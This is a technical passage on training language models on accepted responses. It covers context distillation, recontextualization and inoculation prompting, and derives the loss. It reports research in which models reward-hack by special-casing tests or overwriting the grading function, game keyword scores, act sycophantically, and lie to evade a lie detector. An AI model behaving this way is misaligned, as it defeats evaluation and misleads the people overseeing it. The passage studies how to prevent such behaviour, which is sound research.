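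Kou and colleagues measured how often a model judge preferred the student's answers to GPT-4o's. On geometry problems, Qwen2.5-7B won 61.3% of comparisons after initial fine-tuning on teacher answers, 67.8% after further fine-tuning on teacher answers, and 72.4% with the new method. On a creative-writing task the figures were 53.8%, 35.2% and 58.8%. They conclude that a second stage of imitation makes the student worse, which is true of their writing and image tasks but not of these geometry results. On both tasks, using the student's own unlabelled samples improved the win rate more than further teacher answers did. The size of the gain is less certain because each win rate came from a single judge, even in mathematics, where checking against known answers would have been more reliable.

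## What the prompt says when a response is sampled and when it is trained on

Each accepted response enters the training set with a prompt, which need not be the prompt that produced it. A developer can add an instruction before sampling and delete it before training, or add one only for training. The loss then uses two prompts:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{A}}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x_{\text{train}}),\qquad y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x_{\text{sample}})$$

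Training on the same accepted responses can make a behaviour more or less common, depending on $x_{\text{train}}$. The table shows the main combinations for a programming task in which the model can see the tests.

| Method | Instruction when sampling | Instruction when training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positive-only training | None | None |
| Context distillation | "Write a general solution" | None |
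| The perfect-labels experiment | "Pass the tests at any cost" | None |
| Recontextualization | "Write a general solution" | "Pass the tests at any cost" |
| Inoculation prompting | None, or the responses come from an existing dataset | "Pass the tests at any cost" |

### Context distillation

In context distillation, the model answers with helpful instructions in its prompt and is then trained on those answers with the instructions removed. Suppose that telling the model to count the groups of three first raises its pass rate on the pen problem from 3/8 to 7/8, which gives more accepted responses to train on. Training on them without the instruction makes the model more likely to count the groups without being told to. Zelikman and colleagues similarly gave their model hints on problems it had failed, then left the hints out of the training examples.

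According to *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026), Askell and colleagues introduced the name "context distillation" in 2021. They used the method to match the alignment benefits of a long prompt without using space in the model's input. Snell and colleagues extended it in 2022 to prompts containing instructions, worked examples and a scratchpad.

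If a response refers to an instruction that has since been removed from the prompt, training on it can teach the model to cite things that nobody told it. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) uses a filter to prevent this. The researchers showed a small grading model an expert grader's comments on a response and had it write its own assessment. They discarded assessments that mentioned the comments and fine-tuned the model on the rest. This closed about 80% of the performance gap, as much as training on the same amount of the expert's own grading text.

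The instructions don't need to contain task knowledge. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) reports substantial gains from simple, generic instructions and suggests that much of the benefit may come from making the model's output less uncertain. That experiment used a token-level variant, in which the model writes a response without the instructions and learns to match the probabilities it would have given each token with them. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) found that this variant consistently beat training on responses sampled with the instructions.

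### Labels written into the prompt

A developer can also label each response as good or bad in the training prompt, then include the "good" label in the prompt when sampling. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites an early example from 2023, in which Korbak and colleagues tagged pretraining documents as good or bad. This method doesn't strictly train on good responses only, because bad responses are also included in the loss. But the loss raises their probability only when the prompt contains the "bad" label.

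Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, use written feedback as the verdict. Their feedback-conditional policy learns to produce a response $o$ given a prompt $x$ and feedback $c$. Its target is

$$P(o\mid x,c)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(o\mid x)\;p_{\text{env}}(c\mid x,o)$$

where $p_{\text{env}}$ is the chance that the response would attract that feedback. Suppose the reference model gives three responses probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and a reviewer would praise them with probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. The products are 0.18, 0.10 and 0.03, so asking for a praised response gives probabilities of 0.58, 0.32 and 0.10. If the reviewer were a perfect verifier that always praised correct responses and never praised wrong ones, the target would be the reference model restricted to correct responses, which is also the target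 of positive-only training.

The researchers started with Qwen2.5-7B and sampled eight responses per prompt. They dropped prompts on which all eight were correct or all were incorrect, then kept one correct and one incorrect response for each remaining prompt. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote feedback on both. The researchers then trained the Qwen model on each response, with the feedback on that response placed before the prompt.

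In each online round that followed, the researchers put positive feedback in the prompt, sampled four responses and had GPT-5-nano review each one. They then trained the model on each response with the new review replacing the original praise in the prompt. This matters because the model can write a wrong answer even when the prompt describes a correct one. Training on that answer with the original praise would teach the model that the wrong answer deserved praise.

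| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics, five benchmarks | General reasoning, three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| RFT | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Feedback-conditional, first stage only | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| RFT, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Feedback-conditional, with online rounds | 38.7% | 47.8% |

The method did slightly worse than RFT after the first stage and matched GRPO after the online rounds. The comparison doesn't include RFT repeated over online rounds, so it doesn't separate the gain from feedback from the gain from fresh samples. GRPO also trained on GPT-5-nano's scores, although checking against known answers would probably have worked better for mathematics.

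The model learned to produce responses that matched the feedback in the prompt. It scored 63.8% on MATH-500 before training. After training, it scored 68.5% with fully positive feedback in the prompt and 17.1% with fully negative feedback. When the feedback mentioned superfluous code, 74.3% of responses contained code.

This sensitivity caused a problem over repeated rounds because some of the positive feedback included praise for concise answers. As the model's answers got shorter, GPT-5-nano generated reviews describing them as concise, and training on those reviews shortened the next answers further. Luo and colleagues had to remove feedback about length, after which responses grew steadily longer. They also tried feedback in the style of a casual user, which lowered average mathematics accuracy from 35.3% to 32.8% in a smaller-batch version of the experiment.

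### The perfect-labels experiment

Context distillation passes on whatever the instruction encouraged, even if a filter removes the most obvious results. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner, 2025) demonstrated this with programming problems. Each prompt included several tests, one of them wrong, so a program could pass them all only by treating a particular input as a special case. The researchers counted any such program as a hack.

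The researchers sampled from GPT-4o-mini with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) telling it to pass the tests even if it had to special-case the solution, or it would get no reward. With this prompt, 28% of responses were hacks. The researchers drew ten responses per problem and kept one that another model had judged honest. They then inspected the set by hand and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed, leaving 146 examples.

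When they trained GPT-4o-mini on these examples and kept the instruction to pass the tests in the training prompt, the model hacked less than before on new problems of the same kind. When they left the instruction out, it hacked significantly more than before, although no accepted response contained a hack.

The cause appears to be the reasoning that came before the code. Azarbal and colleagues found that 50% of the accepted responses mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% identified one as wrong. One task was to write a function that returns the smallest of three numbers. The reasoning in one response mentioned that a test gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0, and discussed a conditional to work around it, but the final code was the correct function. The filter accepted the response because the code did not special-case the test, and training on it raised the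 probability of the reasoning as well as the code.

This can outweigh the honest endings. For example, suppose the model reasons about passing the tests 10% of the time normally and 60% of the time under the instruction, and that it hacks 40% of the time after such reasoning and 2% of the time otherwise.

| | Test-focused reasoning | Hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, no instruction | 10% | 5.8% |
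| Before training, with the instruction | 60% | 24.8% |
| Accepted responses sampled with the instruction | 48% | 0% |
| After training without the instruction, if only the reasoning changes | 48% | 20.2% |
| The same, if the honest endings also halve both hacking rates | 48% | 10.1% |

Even in the last row, the model hacks more after training than before. But if it had already used test-focused reasoning 90% of the time, its hacking rate would have started at 36.2%, and the same training would have lowered it.

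The results on other models fit this pattern. Training on GPT-4o-mini's accepted responses without the instruction increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked often to begin with. In every model, hacking was more common after training without the instruction than after training with it.

A rival explanation is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though their content seems unrelated. Researchers have mostly seen it between copies of the same model, so it can't easily explain an effect across different models. It may still have added to the effect in GPT-4o-mini, where the rise was largest.

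Readers raised several objections in the comments:

- **The filter may have selected unusual problems.** One reader suspected that it removed the problems where hacking comes naturally, leaving those where the model discusses a hack but has no good way to carry it out. The researchers replied that sampling ten times per problem usually gave them an honest response even on problems with high hacking rates.
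- **The judge may have missed hacks.** The researchers answered that the set was small enough to check largely by hand. They had also seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, where the model picked one of two programs and no judge was needed.
- **Most reasoning may have been innocent.** In a random sample of ten responses that the researchers posted in reply, seven looked innocent, two suspicious and one borderline. So a minority of clearly suspicious responses may have been enough.
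- **Filtering is itself a change of distribution.** The training responses contain no hacks, while the model is free to hack in the test, so the two settings differ even though the problems are of the same kind.

Another objection weakens the experiment's most striking comparison. Training on honest responses without the instruction produced nearly as much hacking as "standard" training on hacks alone, but the standard training kept the instruction that asked for hacks. The inoculation experiments below show that such a prompt limits how much hacking a model learns.

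The most informative follow-up would be to train on the code without the reasoning. If the rise disappeared, the reasoning would be the cause. The researchers agreed that this would be valuable but had not tried it. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) suggests that deleting suspicious passages may not be enough. In that study, a model auditor found only one more unsafe record among 1,200 that had already passed a keyword filter, and removing it did not reduce the transfer of destructive behaviour (35.5% before, 41.8% after). Results varied widely between training runs.

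### Recontextualization

If removing a bad instruction spreads bad behaviour, the opposite change might prevent it. In recontextualization, which *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* summarises, the model answers a prompt containing an instruction not to misbehave, then is trained on those answers with a prompt that allows misbehaviour. Azarbal and colleagues developed it for cases where the label rewards something unwanted and would be hard to correct.

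Two of the tests used one round of best-of-$N$ selection on GPT-4.1-mini. In the first, users gave the model a task and a measure that was easy to game, such as the number of keywords. A judge scored 50 responses on that measure, and the model trained on the best. This made gaming more common. Adding an instruction to overfit to the criteria "for fun" to the training prompts, but not the sampling prompts, reduced gaming below its starting level.

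The sampling and training prompts had to differ. Gaming increased whenever they were the same, whether they encouraged, discouraged or ignored it. A general request to overfit worked better than a description of the specific trick, so a developer may not have to predict exactly how a model will cheat.

The second experiment used Python problems in which one of the three tests was wrong, and selected the programs that passed most tests. Ordinary training increased hacking. The best results came from sampling programs with an instruction never to hard-code the tests, then training on the selected ones with that instruction replaced by one to do anything to pass the tests.

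The researchers ran three rounds of expert iteration on Qwen3-8B-Base with a score that rewarded both quality and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users to please them. On prompts that invited sycophancy, recontextualization produced responses of the same quality as ordinary training, but less sycophantic.

The evidence from reinforcement learning is weaker. Azarbal and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO and a reward that favoured lies missed by a lie detector. Recontextualization reduced deception when the detector caught 70% of lies. But the researchers later found that random training prompts did about as well. The mismatched prompts had pushed many responses outside the range in which GRPO makes updates, which held back training in general.

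With a better detector, which caught 95% of lies, recontextualization did slightly worse than ordinary training. Ordinary training cut deception from 11.2% to 4.4% and reached a true reward of 1.90, while recontextualization cut it to 6.0% and reached 1.71. Recontextualized models also followed instructions somewhat less well in several tests. This isn't surprising, since every training prompt in the deception experiment told the model to lie, but only about a quarter of its responses were deceptive at the start.

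### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting changes only the training prompt, so a developer can use it on responses that already exist. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) took datasets that taught a useful skill together with an unwanted behaviour and added a request for that behaviour to each prompt. They then tested the trained models without the request.

| Task and model | Unwanted behaviour in the data | Result with inoculation |
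|---|---|---|
| Python problems, Qwen-2-7B | Hard-coding the answer to the visible test | Two of four prompts left the model better than before training, even when every example was a hack |
| Scoring restaurant reviews, Llama 3 8B | Giving high scores to reviews that mention ambience | The best prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to this shortcut |
| Greatest common divisors, Gemma 2B | Always agreeing with the user's answer | Most prompts stating that the user was right reduced sycophancy, with a small loss of accuracy |
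| Replies to Reddit posts, Qwen-2-7B | Harassment | Four of five prompts reduced harassment more than a safety instruction at test time did |

In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on responses that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt said that the model always speaks Spanish, the trained model wrote in capitals but still answered in English.

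Small changes in the prompt's wording matter. In the divisor task, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". The request also has to describe the right behaviour. Asking for praise, for example, did not reduce agreement with wrong answers.

Requesting a behaviour that the data don't contain seems to do little damage. Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss of performance when they inoculated clean datasets, although instruction following declined after training on the Reddit data. After inoculation, two of six models were more likely to misbehave when asked to, and one of these also complied with more harmful requests in general. Preliminary experiments on two of the tasks suggested that inoculation protected less well with longer training.

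Reduced sycophancy also doesn't guarantee correct answers. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* rebuilt the divisor task to prevent shortcuts and found that inoculated models rarely both rejected the user's false claim and gave the right answer.

Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to its risk reports, which *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* cites. The technique gives only partial protection in reinforcement learning. In every run in *Steering RL Training*, Qwen3-4B learned to overwrite the function that graded its programs. Inoculation reduced this only modestly, and results varied widely between runs.

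### Why the training prompt matters

Part of the explanation is that training on a response changes a model most when that response was unlikely. Suppose a model writes either a hack, with probability $p$, or an honest program, and the hack is accepted. The gradient raises the hack's score relative to the honest program's in proportion to $1-p$. If $p$ is 0.05 under a neutral prompt, $1-p$ is 0.95. If a request for hacks raises $p$ to 0.8, $1-p$ falls to 0.2, so the model learns much less hacking from the same example.

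This also explains the perfect-labels result. Reasoning about how to pass the tests is unexpected under a neutral prompt, so training with that prompt strongly reinforces it. Under an instruction to pass the tests at any cost, the honest code is the less expected part of the response, so the model mainly learns restraint. Recontextualization uses the same effect by pairing good behaviour with a prompt that makes it less likely.

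If this is right, prompts that bring out a behaviour more strongly should protect against it better. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between the two in four settings. But none of their prompts made Qwen-2-7B hack before training, and they still protected against hacking. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) also reports prompts that often failed to bring out the behaviour. These cases don't rule out the explanation, because a prompt can raise the probability of a hack from one in a million to one in a thousand without producing any in a few hundred samples. But they mean a developer can't rely on sampling alone to choose a prompt.

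The model may also learn to show a behaviour only when the training prompt is present. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that even a fixed but arbitrary training prompt can keep a trait from appearing when the prompt is absent. The wanted trait can become weaker at test time for the same reason. This effect can't be the full explanation, since unrelated instructions protected much less than relevant ones in the experiments by Wichers and colleagues.

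The behaviour can therefore return when a later prompt resembles the training prompt. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. The model showed almost no misalignment on standard questions but gave misaligned answers when the questions had a similar educational framing. Tan and colleagues found that even the system prompt "You write secure code" could bring out misalignment in a model inoculated against the effects of insecure code.

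A third explanation is that the prompt changes what the behaviour implies, so a model that cheats with permission is less likely to adopt the character of a cheat. Recent evidence counts against this. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good values, but hacking still led to wider misalignment. *Inoculation prompting hides misalignment* compared meaningful and meaningless training prompts that suppressed behaviour equally. The prompt's meaning had no detectable effect on the model's internal representation of the trait (−0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.052 to 0.039). Permission may still contribute in other settings, but expected responses and learned conditions explain more of the results.

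### Choosing the two prompts

When the labels are reliable, the safest choice is to train with the prompt that users will see. Extra instructions in the sampling prompt are useful if the developer wants the model to follow them all the time, as with "check each step". The developer should remove responses that refer to an instruction missing from the training prompt. If an instruction pushes the model to pass by any means, the developer should leave it out of the sampling prompt or keep it in the training prompt too, because filtering on final answers will not remove the reasoning that the instruction produces.

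When the label accepts some unwanted behaviour, the first step is to correct the label, as in the Countdown-Code experiment. If no better check is available, sampling with an instruction against the behaviour produces fewer bad responses, and the training prompt can then be neutral or permissive. A permissive prompt gives more protection when the labels are poor, but it weakens instruction following somewhat. When the labels are good, it can do more harm than good, as it did with the 95% lie detector.

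Developers can vary the wording of a permissive instruction, which Riché and Warncke found makes the model less dependent on one prompt. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds the instruction only to examples that mix wanted and unwanted traits, and gives clean examples a range of other prompts, including some that ask for the opposite. In *Sealing Conditional Misalignment in Inoculation Prompting*, Gautam and Shah (2026) propose a further stage of consistency training, which takes little compute and teaches a model to behave the same way across different prompts. The developer should then test the model with both ordinary prompts and prompts that resemble the permissive instruction, since the latter can bring back behaviour that testing with ordinary prompts alone would miss.

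## The basic loss: raising the likelihood of accepted responses

Once a developer has the accepted responses and has chosen the training prompt, the rest of the round is ordinary fine-tuning with the negative log-likelihood loss. The exact target of this loss is the reference model's distribution with the rejected responses removed. The derivation below applies when sampling and training use the same prompt.

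### The filtered distribution

Let $s(y,x)$ be 1 if the label accepts response $y$ to prompt $x$, and 0 if it doesn't. The chance that the reference model produces $y$ and the filter keeps it is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,s(y,x)$. Summing this over all responses gives the pass rate, $Z(x)$. Dividing by the pass rate gives the distribution of the responses that remain:

$$q(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,s(y,x)}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,s(y,x)$$

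Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, of which A and B are desirable. The pass rate is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6.

| Response | Reference probability | Label | Filtered probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.833 |
| B | 0.1 | 1 | 0.167 |
| C | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Filtering multiplies the probability of every accepted response by the same factor, 1/0.6, so A stays five times as likely as B. If B is the better answer, a pass-or-fail label doesn't raise its probability relative to A's.

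Because $q/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ equals $1/Z$ for every accepted response, the divergence of the filtered distribution from the reference model depends only on the pass rate:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=-\log Z=-\log 0.6=0.511\text{ nats}$$

At a pass rate of 0.8 the divergence is 0.22 nats, and at 0.02 it is 3.91, so hard prompts require a much larger change. For any distribution $p$ that gives probability only to accepted responses, $\mathrm{KL}(p,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathrm{KL}(p,q)-\log Z$. This is smallest when $p=q$, so no policy that always succeeds can be closer to the reference model than $q$. For example, a policy that always answered A would have a divergence of 0.693 nats.

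The model has to learn this distribution one token at a time. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, defines the target for each token as its probability given that the response eventually succeeds. By Bayes' rule, this is

$$q(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\,\frac{V(y_{\le t})}{V(y_{<t})}$$

where $V$ is the chance that the reference model reaches an accepted response from the text so far. Suppose A and C start with one token and B and D with another. The first token has probability 0.8 and leads to success 62.5% of the time, so its filtered probability is 0.8 × 0.625/0.6 = 0.833. This is a small change because the other token leads to success nearly as often (50%). Most of the change comes at the next token, where A separates from C and B from D.

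Russo proves that moving exactly to the filtered distribution can't lower the success rate. He also shows that the relative improvement from changing a token's distribution equals the chi-squared divergence, which measures the size of the change as the average squared relative change in probability. In the example, changing only the first token's distribution raises the success rate from 0.6 to 0.604, a relative gain of 0.7%, which matches the divergence of 0.007.

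So if the model's choices barely affect success, training barely changes the model. Russo gives the example of a policy that chooses equally often between two options, which succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Filtering shifts the probabilities of choosing them to 49.5% and 50.5%, and success rises from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible gain. This could happen with user ratings if two styles of answer please almost the same share of users. It can't happen with a verifier that always scores the same response the same way, because the exact filtered distribution then succeeds every time. In practice, a network trained on a limited sample only approximates that distribution, so these guarantees no longer strictly hold.

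### From the divergence to the loss

Training should bring the policy $\pi_\theta$ close to $q$. The forward KL between them splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q,\pi_\theta)=\sum_y q(y\mid x)\log q(y\mid x)-\sum_y q(y\mid x)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The first part doesn't depend on $\theta$, so minimising the divergence means minimising the second part, which is the expected negative log-likelihood of a response drawn from $q$. Accepted responses are draws from $q$, so we can estimate this expectation by averaging their negative log-likelihoods, which gives the loss defined earlier.

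In the four-response example, the expected loss starts at 0.961 and can't fall below 0.451, which is the entropy of $q$. The difference is the 0.511 nats calculated above. The minimum is above zero because two responses are acceptable and the model can't predict with certainty which one comes next.

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) attributes the stability of positive-only training to this limit. A loss that also lowers the log-probability of failures has no such limit, because that log-probability can decrease indefinitely.

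The derivation assumes enough samples to represent all of $q$. With eight samples, B is absent 43% of the time. When that happens, the training set contains only A, and the loss pushes the model towards always answering A.

### The expectation-maximization derivation

Abdolmaleki and colleagues reach the same loss from a different starting point. Let $S$ be the event that a response succeeds and $p(S\mid y,x)$ its probability for response $y$. Their objective is the logarithm of the policy's success rate, $\log P_\pi(S\mid x)$, which they maximise using expectation-maximization (EM). EM alternates between building a lower bound on an objective and raising that bound.

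For any response that can succeed, Bayes' rule gives $P_\pi(S\mid x)=\pi(y\mid x)\,p(S\mid y,x)/p_\pi(y\mid S,x)$. Taking logarithms, adding and subtracting $\log q(y\mid x)$ for some distribution $q$, and averaging over $q$ gives

$$\log P_\pi(S\mid x)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)\,p(S\mid y,x)}{q(y\mid x)}\right]}_{\text{lower bound}}+\mathrm{KL}\big(q,\;p_\pi(\cdot\mid S,x)\big)$$

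The first term is a lower bound because a KL divergence is never negative.

**The E-step** fixes the policy at $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and chooses $q$ to make the bound as tight as possible. The KL term becomes zero when $q$ equals the filtered distribution $p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid S,x)$. Sampling and filtering carry out this step.

**The M-step** holds $q$ fixed and updates the policy to raise the bound. Only the term $\mathbb{E}_q[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)]$ depends on the policy, so this step is maximum-likelihood training on the accepted responses.

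The bound equals the log success rate at the reference model, so any policy that raises the bound from there raises the log success rate by at least as much. The table shows this for the four-response example.

| Probabilities of A, B, C, D | Pass rate | Log pass rate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 (reference) | 0.60 | −0.511 | −0.511 |
| 0.6, 0.15, 0.2, 0.05 | 0.75 | −0.288 | −0.291 |
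| 0.833, 0.167, 0, 0 (filtered) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | −∞ |

The last policy always succeeds, but it has the worst possible bound because it never produces B. The pass rate does not measure variety among correct answers, whereas the loss is low only if every accepted response in the training set stays reasonably likely.

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, also describe training on filtered data as maximising a lower bound on the reinforcement-learning objective. They reweight the examples to tighten the bound.

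The EM derivation also covers scores. Abdolmaleki and colleagues set $p(S\mid y,x)\propto\exp(f(y,x)/\eta)$, where $f$ is the score and the temperature $\eta$ controls how strongly training favours high scores. With $M$ samples for a prompt, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{j=1}^{M}w_j\log\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x),\qquad w_j=\frac{\exp(f_j/\eta)}{\sum_{k}\exp(f_k/\eta)}$$

The table applies this to the two prompts used earlier to compare labelling rules.

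| Temperature | Easier prompt (scores 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.60) | Harder prompt (scores 0.40, 0.12, 0.08, 0.00) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28, 0.27, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.32, 0.24, 0.23, 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.18, 0.02 | 0.89, 0.05, 0.04, 0.02 |

A very low temperature amounts to keeping only the best of the $M$ responses, and a very high temperature amounts to training on all of them. At any temperature, even the response that scored zero gets positive weight, so the model imitates poor responses a little. As with other per-prompt rules, the best response to a prompt gets the most weight even if it is poor.

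Setting every weight to 1 or 0 gives the filtered loss. Abdolmaleki and colleagues note that researchers who trained policies on fixed datasets often got better results with these binary weights. One justification for the smooth weights is that their target distribution maximises the average score minus $\eta$ times the reverse KL from the reference model.

### The link to policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods change the model in the direction that most quickly raises its expected reward. With a reward of 1 for accepted responses and 0 for the rest, the expected reward is the current policy's pass rate, $p_\theta(x)$. Since $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$,

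$$\nabla_\theta\,p_\theta(x)=\sum_y s(y,x)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[s(y,x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, estimates this by sampling responses and averaging the bracketed term. Failures contribute zero, so the estimate is a sum of $\nabla\log\pi$ over the accepted responses, which is also the fine-tuning gradient. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) compares the two formulas, which differ only in the reward and in where the responses come from.

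If a developer pools all the accepted responses and weights them equally, the first training step follows the gradient of the average pass rate. Dividing by the number of accepted responses instead of the number of samples only changes the step's length. The match is exact only at the first step, because after that the policy differs from the model that produced the samples. Xiong and colleagues correct for this in RAFT++ by weighting each token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when sampled.

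The result changes if every prompt gets equal weight, which means averaging over each prompt's accepted responses before averaging across prompts. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, give a short proof that the average over successes is the gradient of the log pass rate:

$$\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)=\frac{\nabla_\theta\,p_\theta(x)}{p_\theta(x)}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\big|\;y\text{ accepted}\big]$$

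The factor $1/p_\theta(x)$ gives more weight to accepted responses on hard prompts. Suppose eight samples per prompt yield six accepted responses on an easy prompt and one on a hard prompt. Pooling gives each response a weight of 1/7, so the easy prompt accounts for 86% of the total weight. With equal weight per prompt, each prompt accounts for half, and the one accepted response on the hard prompt counts six times as much as each one on the easy prompt. Per-prompt caps on pooled data have a similar but weaker effect.

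A prompt with no accepted responses still contributes nothing, which limits how far this can favour hard prompts. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that with $N$ samples per prompt, the expected gradient is

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p}\,\nabla_\theta\,p=\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1}{k}\,\nabla_\theta\,\text{pass@}k$$

Pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$, and its gradient is $k(1-p)^{k-1}\nabla p$. The two sides agree because the resulting terms form a geometric series. Equal weighting therefore raises a mixture of pass@1 through pass@N, whereas pooling raises only pass@1. The table shows how much weight each method gives to the same small improvement in pass rate.

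| Pass rate | Pooled | Equal per prompt, 8 samples | Equal per prompt, 100 samples | Exact log pass rate | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 7.5 | 43 | 50 | 7.1 |

With eight samples per prompt, no prompt can get a weight above 8. Davis and Recht show that sampling each prompt until it has a fixed number of successes makes the objective exactly the logarithm of the pass rate, and quotas of accepted responses do the same. They also show that GRPO approximately maximises the arcsine of the square root of the pass rate, which gives equal weight to prompts with pass rates of 0.2 and 0.8.

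Researchers disagree about whether the logarithm is a better objective. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* argues that it is, because it is the standard objective wherever a model can train on known answers directly. Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, trained with the logarithm's weighting on about 50,000 mathematics problems, matched or beat GRPO on four benchmarks, and pass@k rose above the untrained model's in seven of eight comparisons. A smaller model trained repeatedly on GSM8K improved more slowly than with GRPO at first but overtook it after about 30 passes through the data. However, the algorithm subtracts each prompt's average reward, which gives failed responses a negative weight. The results therefore support favouring hard prompts but don't test positive-only training.

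Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer the logarithm to the plain pass rate. With a single prompt, both objectives have the same optimum, and a model that could learn to solve every prompt would maximize both. The choice matters when limited training or model capacity forces trade-offs between prompts, and then it depends on which prompts the developer most wants the model to improve on.

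It also depends on the labels, because label errors matter more on hard prompts. Suppose 5% of bad responses are labeled as accepted. If the model never solves a prompt, the exact logarithm gives that prompt a weight of 1/0.05 = 20, and all of that weight goes to wrong answers.

### How the loss changes each token

At each position, the model gives every token $v$ a score $z_v$, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, $\pi_v=e^{z_v}/\sum_u e^{z_u}$. If the accepted response has token $a$ at that position, then $\log\pi_a=z_a-\log\sum_u e^{z_u}$, and differentiating gives

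$$\frac{\partial\log\pi_a}{\partial z_v}=\mathbf{1}[v=a]-\pi_v$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[v=a]$ is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for all others. A training step raises the sampled token's logit in proportion to $1-\pi_a$. It lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability, even if that token could also lead to a correct answer.

In the pen problem, a correct solution could start with "Divide" (twelve by three) or "Four" (groups of three), and a wrong one with "Multiply" (twelve by two). Suppose the model gives these words probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The table shows the effect of one step of size one on the logits, first from rewarding a correct response that starts with "Divide", then from penalising a wrong one that starts with "Multiply".

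| | "Divide" (right) | "Four" (right) | "Multiply" (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.500 |
| After rewarding "Divide" | 0.564 | 0.153 | 0.283 |
| After penalising "Multiply" | 0.425 | 0.256 | 0.318 |

Rewarding "Divide" makes "Four" less likely, even though "Four" also leads to the right answer. Penalising "Multiply" reverses the signs, lowering its logit and raising the others in proportion to their probabilities. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, use this contrast to explain why training on successes alone reduces variety. They also point out that penalties barely affect almost certain tokens, such as ordinary grammar in a wrong answer, because the change is proportional to $1-\pi_a$.

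Raising a token's logit doesn't always raise its probability, though. If the probabilities were 0.60 for "Divide", 0.25 for "Four" and 0.15 for "Multiply", penalising "Multiply" would raise "Divide" to 0.74 but lower "Four" to 0.22, because the logit of "Divide" rises more. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect, in which most of the freed probability goes to the token that was already most likely. The effect is stronger when the penalised token is rare. Penalties therefore spread probability over the alternatives best when the model is making a common mistake.

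In positive-only training, other accepted responses can correct the loss of variety. The average change in each logit over the filtered distribution is proportional to $q_v-\pi_v$, which is zero once the policy matches the target. But the correction can be slow. If each of the four responses A to D were a single token, one step of size one on the full filtered distribution would raise the pass rate from 0.60 to 0.72 but lower B's probability from 0.100 to 0.096. Further training on the same data would eventually raise B's probability to 0.167. If B never appeared in the sample, its probability would keep falling.

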